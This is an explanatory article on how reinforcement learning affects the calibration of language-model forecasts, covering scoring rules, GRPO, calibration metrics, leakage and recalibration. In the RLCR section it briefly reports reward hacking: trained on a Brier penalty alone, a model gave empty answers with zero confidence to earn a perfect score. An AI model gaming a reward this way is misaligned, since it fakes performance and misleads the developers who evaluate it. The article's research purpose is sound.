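# Preserving calibration of forecasts from reasoning language models during reinforcement training

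## Forecasts, calibration and how reinforcement learning changes a model

A probabilistic forecast states the probability that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or of a rate cut by June. Weather services, bookmakers and prediction markets have long produced such forecasts, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do too. Given a question and some news articles, a model writes out its reasoning and then a probability. Developers can improve these probabilities with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. For forecasts, the program scores each probability against what happened. Some of these training runs produce models whose probabilities are about right, while others produce models that assign 99% to events that happen 70%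 of the time.

### What makes a forecast good

*iWinRNFL* (2017), which describes a win probability model for American football, interprets a 70% forecast to mean that if the teams played on from the same position 1,000 times, the favourite would win about 700 of the games. Nobody can replay a game 1,000 times, so calibration has to be checked across many different forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds at other probabilities, such as 20% and 90%. A single defeat after a 70% forecast is therefore almost no evidence of poor calibration.

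Calibration is also easy to achieve. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a model on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. The answer was yes for 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions. A forecaster who knew only the training figure and gave 27% to every test question would have a gap of 1.5 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency. The best calibrated of the trained models had an average gap of 4.3 points. But the constant forecast is useless for judging which events are likelier, because it gives the same 27% to a candidate winning the Portuguese presidential runoff and to American inflation reaching 4%.

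A useful score has to give credit for telling events apart as well as for calibration. The Brier score does both. Write q for the forecast and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. Then

Brier score = (q − y)²

and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On the test questions of Turtel and colleagues the constant 27% would get about 0.204, the model before training got 0.186, and the model they trained on the Brier score got 0.165. The other common choice is the logarithmic score, for which higher is better:

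log score = y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, whereas the Brier score never gets worse than 1.

Both are proper scoring rules. Suppose the event has a true probability p. A scoring rule is proper when no forecast has a better expected score than q = p, and strictly proper when every other forecast does worse. For the Brier score the algebra is short:

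expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss. Not every scoring rule has this property. If the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, then for an event with p = 0.7 the expected loss is 0.42 for an honest forecast of 0.7 but 0.30 for a forecast of 1. Under that rule, a forecaster does best by forecasting 1 whenever p is above 0.5 and 0 whenever it is below.

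The running example from here on is an event with a true probability of 0.7. A model, asked about it many times, writes 0.7 in half its samples and 0.9 in the other half. The formula gives an expected Brier loss of 0.21 for the forecast of 0.7 and 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25 for the forecast of 0.9, the same as for a forecast of 0.5. The expected log scores are −0.61 and −0.76. Over many such events, those forecast at 0.9 would happen only 70% of the time, a gap of 0.2. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by the number of forecasts, would be 0.10 because half the forecasts have a gap of 0.2 and the other half have none.

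### Chance and ignorance

Even the right forecast in this example loses 0.21 on average, and improving the model cannot remove that loss because it comes from aleatoric uncertainty, the chance in the event itself. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of something that already has a definite answer. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, illustrates the difference with a die. One could find out how many sides the die has, but the number a fair six-sided die will show is, for practical purposes, irreducibly random.

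Much of the research on calibrated language models concerns uncertainty due to ignorance, as when a model answers a mathematics or trivia question and states its confidence in the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out in a footnote that once the model has written its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1. A confidence of 70% can still describe the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computation, and can still be checked for calibration, but a better model would move towards certainty. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, treat forecasting as a separate problem for this reason. A forecasting model's output is the probability itself, and 0.7 can remain the right one however capable the model becomes. Most real questions involve both ignorance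 and an unsettled outcome. An election forecaster, for example, may not know about a published poll, and some voters may not have decided yet.

The distinction matters for training because the recorded outcome of a forecasting question is a single draw from the underlying chance, whereas a mathematics problem has the same correct answer every time it is checked. Repeating a forecasting question in a later pass through the data gives the same draw again. Levy notes that a forecast of 1/6 that the die will show a six has the best expected score but never earns the maximum reward, whichever number comes up. When a six does come up, for example, the training step gives the highest reward to whichever sample claimed that a six was certain.

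### Where the probability is

A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then samples one. We can therefore read a forecast from the number the model writes in words or digits, or from the probability it assigns to an answer token such as "yes".

The two can disagree badly when the model reasons first. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) define confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision. They sampled 64 responses per question from three sizes of the Qwen3 model, before any further training, on one set of commonsense questions and one of content-moderation cases. Depending on the model and the data, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the decision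 token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. They think this happens because the reasoning has already reached a conclusion by the time the model gets to that token, and the token merely copies it. Damani and colleagues found much the same on questions that require several steps of reading. For a model they had trained only to answer correctly, the ECE was 0.36 for the answer-token probabilities and 0.37 for the confidence written in words. The token probabilities still carried some information, since they were better than the written confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

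In the running example, the forecast is the number the model writes. Before the model has written any reasoning, it has a one-half chance of ending on "0.9". That probability describes the model's sampling and has no bearing on whether the event will happen. A particular passage of reasoning may then make one of the two numbers almost certain to follow.

### One training step

A rollout is one sampled response, including both the reasoning and the forecast. Turtel and colleagues sample eight rollouts for each question. A program reads the final number in each rollout and scores it against the actual outcome, with the sign of the scoring rule set so that higher is better (the Brier reward is −(q − y)²). It does not score the reasoning separately. The program then subtracts a baseline, the average reward of the eight rollouts, from each rollout's reward. The result is the rollout's advantage.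 The update changes the model's weights to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

This is a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Turtel and colleagues leave out this step.

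Suppose that in the running example four of the eight rollouts end in 0.7 and four in 0.9. With the Brier reward and no division, the figures are these:

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens (chance 0.7) | Reward if it does not (chance 0.3) | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |

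Seven times in ten, the step makes the worse forecast slightly more likely. In the other three cases, the push towards 0.7 is four times as strong. The average push is therefore 0.02 towards the better forecast and 0.02 away from the worse one. The benefit of a proper scoring rule depends entirely on the relative sizes of these pushes, so anything in the training procedure that changes their sizes can change which forecast the model ends up with, even if their directions stay the same.

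### The gradient in two parts

The update in this procedure is a policy gradient. The policy, usually written π, is the model treated as a probability distribution over outputs, and the gradient is the direction to move the weights to increase the expected reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, write this gradient as a sum over the tokens in the response. Each token's term is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability given everything before it, multiplied by the reward minus a baseline. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction, as long as it does not depend on the sampled response. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the gradient of log π averages to zero, and so does the baseline's contribution to the update.

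Each token has its own advantage, the expected gain in reward from choosing it over a token sampled from the policy at that point. Estimating the advantage separately for every token requires a second learned model. GRPO avoids training this second model by giving all tokens in a rollout the same advantage, as if the whole response were a single action.

Now split the response. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, a the answer tokens that state the forecast, and A the advantage of the rollout. The model writes the reasoning first and the answer after it, so the probability of the whole response is π(z | x) times π(a | x, z). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the policy gradient falls into two parts:

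policy gradient = E[A ∇ log π(z | x)] + E[A ∇ log π(a | x, z)]

Here E is the average over questions, outcomes and rollouts, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first part, the reasoning part, makes a passage of reasoning more or less likely as a response to the question. The second, the answer part, takes the passage as fixed and makes the number more or less likely to follow it.

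Both parts use the same advantage A, which is computed from the final number and one outcome. Suppose a rollout weighs the evidence sensibly and forecasts 0.7 for an event that then happens. Its advantage is −0.04, so the reasoning part makes every sentence of its reasoning slightly less likely, including the sound ones. A rollout that reasons its way to an overconfident 0.9 has an advantage of +0.04, so its sentences become more likely. These errors should average out over enough similar questions if the advantages are right on average. It is less clear how far this happens in practice, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single realized outcome can induce reasoning that rationalizes the outcome.

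The reasoning part is also much longer than the answer part. In the experiments of Turtel and colleagues, average response length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens depending on the scoring rule, and a probability takes only a few tokens. Nearly all the terms in the sum therefore belong to the reasoning part. This alone does not show that the reasoning part is responsible when calibration gets worse, but it makes separating the two parts useful, because a developer can block one part of the gradient and keep the other. The answer part can take a different form when the reward depends directly on the model's own probabilities, such as its probability of the correct answer. A lemma in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the reasoning part then keeps the same form, while the answer part becomes the ordinary derivative of the reward, with no need to sample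 an answer.

### A proper score and an overconfident model

Some overconfidence after training follows from the reward itself. A correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. If the model must answer the running example with yes or no, always answering yes gets an average reward of 0.7, while answering yes in 70% of samples gets only 0.58. Training therefore drives the probability of "yes" towards 1.

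Proper scoring rules often fail to prevent this, although in theory they should. Singh and colleagues report that training on the Brier score degrades calibration, even though forecasting the true probability minimizes the expected score. Bereket and Leskovec used the log score to train a model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether suppressing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell. After standard GRPO, the model's ECE was 0.29. In a simulation where they knew the true probabilities, GRPO pushed forecasts to 0.99 for every event that was more likely than not and to 0.01 for the rest. If an event's true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.99 has an expected Brier loss of about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

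Other runs ended with better calibration. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of prediction-market questions. They report greatly improved calibration, with accuracy that matched or beat that of OpenAI's o1, a frontier model of the time. In the 2026 comparison by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, training with each of five proper scoring rules lowered the ECE from 0.11 to between 0.04 and 0.10. When Bereket and Leskovec repeated the gene experiment with two other policy-gradient methods, PPO and RLOO, the ECE was 0.04 or less, compared with 0.29 in the earlier run, which used the same model, data and log-score reward.

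## Measuring calibration before and during training

To test whether training has damaged a model's calibration, a developer needs questions whose answers are unavailable to the model. The cleanest method is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, but that can take months. Most researchers instead backtest by asking the model to forecast, as of a past date, events whose outcomes are already on record. They must keep those outcomes from the model.

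### Keeping outcomes away from the model

Test questions must resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training text ends. The forecast dates must also fall after the last training question resolved, because training on outcomes teaches the model facts as well as any forecasting skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to predict who will win the primaries. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) met the requirement on forecast dates with 1,265 test questions from Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens.

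A model's stated knowledge cutoff is only approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about any meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the meeting to mid-November. They cannot rule out a lucky guess, because press reports in October had already discussed a visit. They suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff or using the model's release date instead.

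Outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions. Suppose someone in 2025 backtests a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set required no forecasting because they had resolved early. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

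Search results can also leak later information, because web pages can be updated while keeping their original publication date. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's o3, to check the news headlines supplied with each question, and dropped questions where it found later information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore information about later events fails, because models cannot reliably identify the date of what they have learned.

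Even a partial leak can greatly lower the Brier score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w, so the Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w), or 75% when w = 0.5. In the running example, a leak of that size would move a leak-free forecast of 0.7 to 0.85 when the event happens and to 0.35 when it does not, and the expected Brier score would drop from 0.21 to about 0.05.

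Leaked outcomes can hide the overconfidence a developer is looking for. A partial leak could make the model look underconfident, for example if events forecast at 0.85 always happened and those at 0.35 never did. With a complete leak, every forecast would be 0 or 1 and correct, so a training run that pushes forecasts to the extremes could appear perfectly calibrated.

A common check for leaks is to compare scores before and after the cutoff and treat better scores on older questions as a warning. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. It flagged four of the five, although the outcomes could not have been in their training data. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months close to its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as a leak. A better test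 is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that was not trained on the outcomes.

### Missing forecasts and repeated measurements

Some responses contain no usable probability. For example, the parser in *AlphaBet* (2026) accepts a forecast only in one exact machine-readable format. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tells the model to give the base rate if it cannot answer, but a model may not comply. Dropping these responses would overstate the performance of a model that often fails to give a usable forecast on hard questions, so the developer should decide how to handle them before training starts.

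Turtel, Franklin and colleagues assign a missing forecast a Brier loss of 1 during training, the worst possible, and 0.25 during evaluation, the same as a forecast of 50%. The evaluation rule is fairly mild. A model with a Brier score of 0.19 on its valid forecasts would score 0.196 overall if 10% of its responses were unusable. Calibration needs a separate rule, because a loss of 0.25 does not place the missing forecast in a bin. Reporting the failure rate next to the calibration figures keeps missing forecasts from being hidden.

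The developer should then apply the same tests to every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that enough passes through the data can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%, and suggests stopping early as one remedy. Testing only the final model would not show when this began. A rising share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% is a useful early sign, because the developer can measure it without knowing any outcomes. It does not prove overconfidence, since a model that has become better informed should also make more extreme forecasts.

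The checkpoint should be chosen on a separate validation set, with the test set kept for the chosen model. Picking the checkpoint with the best test score would favour one that was lucky on those questions. The questions in both sets should come later than the training questions.

### Expected calibration error

To compute the ECE, sort the forecasts into bins. For bin k, let wₖ be its share of all forecasts, qₖ the average forecast and fₖ the fraction of events that happened. Then

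ECE = Σ wₖ |qₖ − fₖ|

Some researchers use bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *CHAIN*. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts, which avoids nearly empty bins. The choice of bins can change the measured ECE. Suppose a model answers 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half for events with a true probability of 0.7. Putting the two answers in separate bins gives an ECE of 0.2, but putting them in the same bin gives zero because the average forecast is 0.7.

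A reliability diagram shows the gap in each bin by plotting the average forecast on the horizontal axis against the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. In the running example, the forecasts of 0.7 are on the diagonal and those of 0.9 are 0.2 below it. Overconfident event forecasts typically fall below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, where unlikely events happen more often than forecast.

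ECE can fall even as a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics problems, states 90% confidence each time and gets 500 right. Its ECE is 0.40. After training, it gets 700 right and states 98% confidence each time, so its ECE falls to 0.28. The improvement comes entirely from the extra correct answers, and the model now states 98% confidence in the 300 it gets wrong, up from 90%.

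*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports positive calibration error (PCE), which adds up the gaps only for bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This prevents improvements in underconfident bins from masking overconfidence elsewhere. But PCE does not fully solve the problem. In the example with 1,000 problems, every answer is in an overconfident bin, so PCE also falls from 0.40 to 0.28. Average confidence and accuracy must be reported separately to show what changed.

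Ma and colleagues tracked confidence and PCE while training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a correctness reward. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. For event forecasts, PCE requires one extra step. A forecast of 5% for events that happen 20% of the time is overconfident even though the stated probability is below the frequency, so the developer first has to restate it as a 95% forecast that the event will not happen.

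### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score contains a calibration term that can be separated from the rest. By the same algebra as for a single event, the average loss within one bin is (qₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ), provided all forecasts in the bin are equal. Averaging over bins and writing f for the overall frequency of the event gives the decomposition that *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) credits to Murphy in 1973:

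Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σ wₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures miscalibration. Statisticians usually call it reliability, although a lower value is better. The second term, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes it as the variance of the forecasts after recalibration. The last term is the uncertainty due to the base rate, which no forecaster can change.

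As an illustration, take two equally common kinds of event, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The overall frequency is 0.7, so the uncertainty term is 0.21 for every forecaster:

| Forecasts | ECE | Miscalibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.9 and 0.5, the true probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| 0.99 and 0.2, correctly ranked but too extreme | 0.195 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.219 |
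| 0.7 or 0.9, chosen at random | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.230 |

The random forecaster has a better (lower) ECE than the extreme one, even though only the extreme forecaster can tell the two kinds of event apart.

Paleka and colleagues give a similar example with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster's ECE is worse, about 0.01 instead of zero, but their Brier score is better, 0.0085 instead of 0.0099.

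Those Brier scores are small only because the events are rare, so comparing scores across question sets can mislead. A skill score adjusts for this by dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty term and subtracting the result from 1. For the news questions in the 2026 comparison by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, the skill score rises from 0.09 before training to 0.19 after training on the Brier score.

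### How much error is noise

A perfectly calibrated forecaster almost never has a measured ECE of zero. If a fair coin lands heads 56 times in 100 tosses, the forecast of 50% has a measured gap of 0.06 despite being correct. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.03 on 1,265 forecasts of independent events, if the forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins with averages of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Individual test sets would usually give values between 0.015 and 0.042. In a bin of n events with probability p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and its average absolute gap from p is about 0.8 times that. With about 126 forecasts in each bin, the expected gap is about 0.015 in the outermost bins and 0.035 in the middle ones, and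 the average over all ten is about 0.03.

On their 1,265 questions, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.043 for market prices and 0.089 for their model before training. The model's ECE is well above what chance would produce, but the market's may be mostly chance. The 95% intervals for their trained models extend about 0.02 on either side, so a difference of 0.01 between two checkpoints means little. With 100 test questions, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.10.

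Simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirm that this upward bias grows as the true calibration error shrinks, so it matters most for the best-calibrated models. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides more miscalibration, because gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bins that minimizes their bound on the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by learning a correction from some of the data and measuring how much that correction improves predictions on the rest.

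The components of the Brier score have this bias, but the overall score does not, because it is a plain average over questions. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, finds that correcting the components' bias increases their variance. Wrongly recorded outcomes are a separate problem because they can make a correct forecast look overconfident. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If 3% of outcomes were reversed, events with a true probability of 99% would appear to happen only 96% of the time.

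### Forecasts that share an outcome

All these calculations assume that outcomes are independent, which is clearly false for some data, such as live sports forecasts. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, analyse 325,922 win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published during 1,848 American football games. A typical game has 175 forecasts but only one final result. If a team leads comfortably for most of the game and then loses, over a hundred forecasts can be wrong together.

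To check calibration, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner count each game once at each of 20 fixed points on the clock. They estimate uncertainty with a form of bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much a result varies. They resample teams within each season because the same teams appear in many games. Resampling individual forecasts would treat every update as a new game and make the uncertainty interval far too narrow.

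News questions have the same problem when several depend on one story. In the worst case, each story produces ten questions with the same forecast and outcome. A set of 1,265 questions would then contain only about 127 independent outcomes, and the noise floor would rise from 0.03 to about 0.09. Repeated sampling creates another kind of dependence. Ma and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, which gives a steadier estimate for those problems but adds no new ones.

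One major event can also favour the wrong model. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting American politics before a presidential election that either side is equally likely to win. A model that treats one candidate's victory as certain will do extremely well half the time, and could rank above a calibrated model that allows for both results. Resampling whole stories helps to show this uncertainty, but it cannot show what would have happened if the election had gone the other way, so the developer needs test periods with different forecast dates and major events.

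### What a trained model has to beat

The simplest baseline is to always forecast the base rate from the training period, such as the 27% for the news questions. A model has to beat this baseline on Brier score, because a constant forecast may already have a low ECE.

Market prices are a much harder baseline. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used Polymarket prices from the model's news cutoff. The prices had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for o1. They excluded questions with no trading because those prices would mean little. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that even active markets can reflect herding or a shortage of traders. Matching the price therefore does not prove that a forecast is correct. These distortions also matter when developers use prices as a training target.

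A model can match the market just by finding its price in a search result. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much the model improves on the crowd's forecast, and even giving the model that forecast. Zhang and Stadie measure this improvement by subtracting the model's Brier loss from the crowd's on each question, so a positive average means that the model added information.

The untrained model after recalibration is the most direct test of whether reinforcement learning was worth the trouble. Recalibration applies a simple formula to finished forecasts and leaves the model unchanged. The usual formulas work on the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)):

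temperature scaling: new log-odds = old log-odds / T

Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The developer chooses T, or a and b, to give the best score on validation questions. A temperature above 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%. With T = 2, for example, 99% becomes 91% and 90% becomes 75%. Platt scaling can also shift all forecasts up or down, which helps if a model's probabilities for "yes" are generally too high.

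*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* argues for comparing training with an external calibrator on the same data, model and computing budget. Without this comparison, researchers may credit reinforcement learning with fixing a distortion that a calibrator with two fitted parameters could have removed. The trained model is also worth recalibrating, because if its Brier score then matches that of the externally calibrated original model, training has not improved the information in the forecasts.

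### What recalibration can repair

In the table above, the forecasts of 0.99 and 0.2 were in the right order but too extreme. Platt scaling with a = 0.37 and b = 0.51 turns them into 0.9 and 0.5, the true probabilities, and reduces the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.170. Temperature scaling cannot raise the 0.2 to 0.5, because it keeps every forecast that starts below 50% below 50%.

The running example is harder to repair. A temperature of 2.6 lowers the forecast of 0.9 to the correct 0.7, but it also lowers the forecast of 0.7, which was already correct, to 0.58. Histogram binning, which replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin, would give 0.7 in both cases. That would fix the calibration without making the model any better at distinguishing events.

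Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive a, never change the ranking of forecasts. If a model gives a likely event 30% and an unlikely one 60%, the unlikely event will still have the higher forecast afterwards. A single formula also works poorly when the errors differ by subject, which Liu and colleagues describe as a common problem. If a model is overconfident about politics and underconfident about sport, one temperature can't correct both. Fitting a separate temperature for each subject would help, but each fit would have fewer questions to use. A calibrator that also takes the question as input can change the ranking, and the survey reports that one such system outperformed models fine-tuned for forecasting.

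A formula that uses only the forecast cannot repair some of the damage from training. In the simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, for example, GRPO left only two forecasts, 0.99 and 0.01. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, those forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.245. Recalibration would change them to 0.75 and 0.25 and lower the score to 0.188. The true probabilities would score 0.167, but such a formula cannot recover them because the model gives the same forecast to a 60% event and a 95% event.

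## Choosing the scoring rule and its target

To reward forecasts, a developer chooses a scoring rule, which is the formula that turns a forecast into a reward, and a target, which is the number the formula compares the forecast with. The target is usually the recorded outcome, 0 or 1, but it can instead be an estimate of the event's probability.

### Why a correctness reward leaves confidence free

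If the model in the running example answers "yes" and adds a confidence, its average reward for correctness is 0.7 whether the stated confidence is 0.7, 0.9 or 0.2. The model gains nothing by stating the right confidence, so its stated confidence can drift up or down while training improves its answers.

In practice, stated confidence drifts upwards. Damani and colleagues used a correctness reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, which lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. But the trained model stated a confidence above 0.9 almost every time, and its confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

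Damani and colleagues asked this model for a confidence only at test time. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, had their models state a confidence throughout training but left it out of the reward. Of the rewards they compared for calibration, this one still produced the most overconfidence, so lack of practice alone probably doesn't explain the overconfidence.

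### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Write c = 1 if the answer is right and c = 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. Then

RLCR reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer with confidence q earns a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². In the running example, "yes" with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the event happens and −0.81 if it does not.

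They prove two things about this reward. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. This follows from the Brier score being proper, since the correctness term does not depend on q. And among answers with honest confidence, the likeliest answer earns the most. With q = p the expected penalty is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

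p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p. An honest "yes" earns 0.49 in the running example and an honest "no" earns 0.09.

The reward needs the correctness term. The Brier penalty alone has an expected value of −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a model can get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues tried the penalty alone on a model they had already trained for correctness. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero and its ECE was zero.

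This trick works only when the model chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. A model that forecasts whether a named event will happen cannot swap the event for a more predictable one. For such questions the negative Brier score needs no correctness term, and Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used it as the only reward.

### Why the penalty needs a limit

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier penalty in RLCR. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for a right answer, S(q, 0) the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the reward for being right. A model that states its honest confidence expects

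W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

The honest value of q minimizes the expected penalty, so a small change in q around it has no first-order effect on that penalty. The slope of W is therefore λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. An answer more likely to be correct always earns at least as much if the bracketed difference never exceeds λ. For the Brier penalty the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough.

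For the logarithmic penalty the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. No finite λ is enough. With λ = 1, the honest expected reward is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and this is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would therefore do better to throw the question away.

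Tan and colleagues extend the argument to rewards in which the bonus for being right can vary with confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, with f rising and g falling as q rises. Honest confidence is optimal when qf′(q) = −(1 − q)g′(q) at every q. If that holds, the model never gains from a worse answer as long as a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as an equally unconfident wrong one. RLCR only just meets this condition, because both rewards approach 0 as q does. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty breaks it, because the reward then approaches −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

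### How well RLCR works

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing neither, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and its confidence in it. They also tried training a second model to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right, which takes more compute.

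| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point. On mathematics problems it reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate confidence model did just as well and had a slightly better Brier score. So RLCR's main advantage is that it needs one model instead of two. Its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still poor.

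The written analysis of uncertainty explains only a little of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model for the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they instructed the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09. The gain also depends on the starting model. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 with OLMo-2, another 7-billion-parameter model, but only 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

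### When honest guesses earn too little

RLCR's reward has the right optimum, but it can be too flat for a model to find that optimum when its chance of being correct is near zero. An answer with probability p of being correct, given with confidence p, earns an expected reward of p². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. This difference may be too small to train the model to look for a better guess on a hard question.

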